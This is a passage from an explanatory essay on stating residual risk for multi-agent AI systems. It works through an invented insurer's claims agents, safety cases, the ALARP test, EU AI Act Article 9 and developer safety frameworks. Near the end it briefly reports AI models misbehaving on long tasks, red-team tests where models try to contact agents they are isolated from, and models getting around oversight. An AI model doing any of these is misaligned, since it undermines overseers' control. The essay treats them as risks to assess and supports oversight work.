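GovTech also wants every control to be easy to validate once a team has implemented it correctly. But a correctly implemented control can still be weak. The insurer's monitor runs as its builders intended, yet it flags only 40% of the claims that fooled all three reviewers. A register needs a column for each control's measured strength and the date it was measured.

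Some risks between agents fit the format poorly. Khoo and colleagues trace each risk to an element of the system and to one of three failure modes: an agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. None of these describes R2, in which three agents make payments that their permissions allow. The framework does cover how agents connect, and it lists false information that spreads because nobody corrects it. GovTech also warns of residual risks that arise when a system's capabilities interact. A careful team could therefore find a place for R2, but nothing in the format would prompt them to look for it.

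Readers can learn little about how safe a system is from the length of its risk register. In Khoo and colleagues' two examples, 10 risks remain after the cut-offs for an imaginary research agent, and 25 of 48 remain for a coding agent, partly because the coding agent's company is more cautious and sets a lower cut-off for likelihood. A reader who doesn't know the cut-offs might think that company had done worse.

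### Safety cases

A safety case is a document that sets out the reasoning connecting a test to a conclusion, which a row in a register has no room for. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes it as a report that uses evidence to make an orderly argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments about security or other properties.

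A small case for R1 could look like this:

- Claim: everyday claims that the reviewers misjudge together cost the company no more than $275,000 a year.
- Evidence: 25 of 500 planted claims won the vote, and the monitor flagged 12 of those 25.
- Argument: the planted claims are like the bad claims the company really receives, so the vote and the monitor should do about as well on those. Each wrong payment costs at most $5,000.
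- Doubts: whoever wrote the planted claims may have used too few templates. Fraudsters may learn what gets through and send more of it. The provider may have changed the model since the test.

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, because the claim fails if the doubt is correct. Each defeater must be answered or listed in the statement as an open question. The second doubt is the hardest for the insurer to answer, because a test on last year's types of fraud can't resolve it.

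Authors often leave out the argument that explains why their evidence supports a claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published example that claimed an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and listed evidence directly below, without explaining why that evidence was enough. If the argument were missing from R1's case, a reader would see "25 of 500" under "no more than $275,000" and might not think to ask who wrote the 500 claims.

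Their larger criticism is that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end, from tests of a finished system. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. They want work on the case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. The insurer can follow this advice only in part, because it buys its models and can't see how the vendor trained them. But it can record its own design decisions, such as hiding the assessor's recommendation, and the reasons for them.

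Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages of development, since the stages affect one another. The same objection applies to separate cases for separate agents. Even if the cases for the three paying agents were each sound, they would not show whether the yearly cap holds.

The person who writes a safety case usually wants the system approved. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that building an argument for safety can encourage motivated reasoning. Safety engineers speak of "paper safety" when a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. In the same piece, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking.

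Some AI researchers suggest giving reviewers a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a fair warning against building a regulatory regime on risk cases, but the objection is weaker at the insurer, where a sceptical colleague could write two pages against the R1 case in an afternoon.

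### As low as reasonably practicable

A statement or a safety case doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. A company can set a limit in advance, such as $200,000 a year for R1. R1's best estimate is within that limit but the top of its range is above it, so the company also has to specify which of the two the limit applies to.

British safety law often uses another test, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held in effect that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer may therefore have to take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it saves.

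By this test, the insurer can't yet accept R1. A non-model check of dates and outside records costs $50,000 a year and would save $145,000 across R1 and R3. The head of claims should pay for it or record why not. Two more reviewers would cost $40,000, which is 1.6 times the $25,000 they would save. The test has no numerical threshold for "grossly disproportionate", so two reasonable managers could disagree about whether that cost qualifies. Once the non-model check is in place, the reviewers would save only about half as much, and the case against hiring them would be stronger.

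The test was designed for danger to people, whose lives an employer should not trade for small savings. When only its own money is at stake, the company can reasonably decline any control that costs more than it saves. This reasoning doesn't cover harm to honest claimants, because they bear the harm while the company keeps the savings.

The test also depends on which precautions someone thought of and on an estimate of the risk. For R4, an $80,000 safeguard costs 16 times what it saves at one end of the range and about a sixth of what it saves at the other, so the test can't show whether the safeguard is reasonable. It can show that cheap precautions are reasonable, such as hiding a recommendation, which costs almost nothing and would be justified at any frequency.

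### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, residual risk is becoming a legal term for makers of AI systems. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. They must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that doesn't mention cost. They must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. If the insurer did this for R1, it would decide what share of planted claims may win the vote before it planted any, so it couldn't later say that 5% had been its target.

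Article 9 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who within the company should decide. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the insurer's $190,000 would not count, though harm to a wrongly refused claimant might. It also excludes risks that can't reasonably be reduced through design, development or technical information. A provider could comply with Article 9 and still need to report those risks to its partners.

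Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention several agents working together. It requires providers to consider "possible interaction", but this means interaction between the Act's own requirements. The duty to judge the overall risk is more useful, because if several agents count as one system, a provider can't meet it by assessing each agent alone. However, Article 9 has no test for when several agents count as one system.

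These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates apply whether or not technical standards are ready, and systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The invented insurer handles claims for damage, so it probably falls outside them.

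Since 2 August 2026, a broader duty has required providers of systems such as chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Customers who know that an agent is involved still don't know how often it is wrong.

### What AI developers report

Developers of the most capable models publish system cards, which describe a model and how it was tested, and increasingly publish risk reports as well. These documents can support a claim about one component, but they can't cover the insurer's arrangement of agents, which the developer has never seen.

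Some of these documents also have a narrow scope by design. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with catastrophic risks as defined in California law and systemic risks as defined in European law. A claims department's loss of $190,000 a year is far too small to count as either. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use in which a model might get around oversight.

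Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. OpenAI went into more detail in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

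The proposal is unusually specific about how risk is accepted. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and any one could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The insurer could apply the same automatic pause to its payments, although every pause would also delay honest claimants.

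The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to the use of models inside or outside the company. They therefore don't cover what happens once a customer's agents start working together.

By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. To test interactions between agents, the company says it has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents from which they should be isolated. This test is sensible after an incident that began with an unauthorised message board, but the insurer can learn little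 from it about R1 or R2, because those risks arise among agents that use only the channels and permissions they are supposed to have.

OpenAI's July account of the long-task model comes closer to a residual-risk statement. The company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity. To use this as an estimate, a reader would want to know how many unwanted actions there were, how many the safeguards missed, and who judged the severity. A replay of known failures also can't show how the safeguards would handle new ones.

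Outside assessors may fill some of these gaps. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms under which four organisations began work at OpenAI in November 2026, and complains that their access falls short of what the company's chief executive promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. An insurer could offer its own auditor the same terms at little cost.
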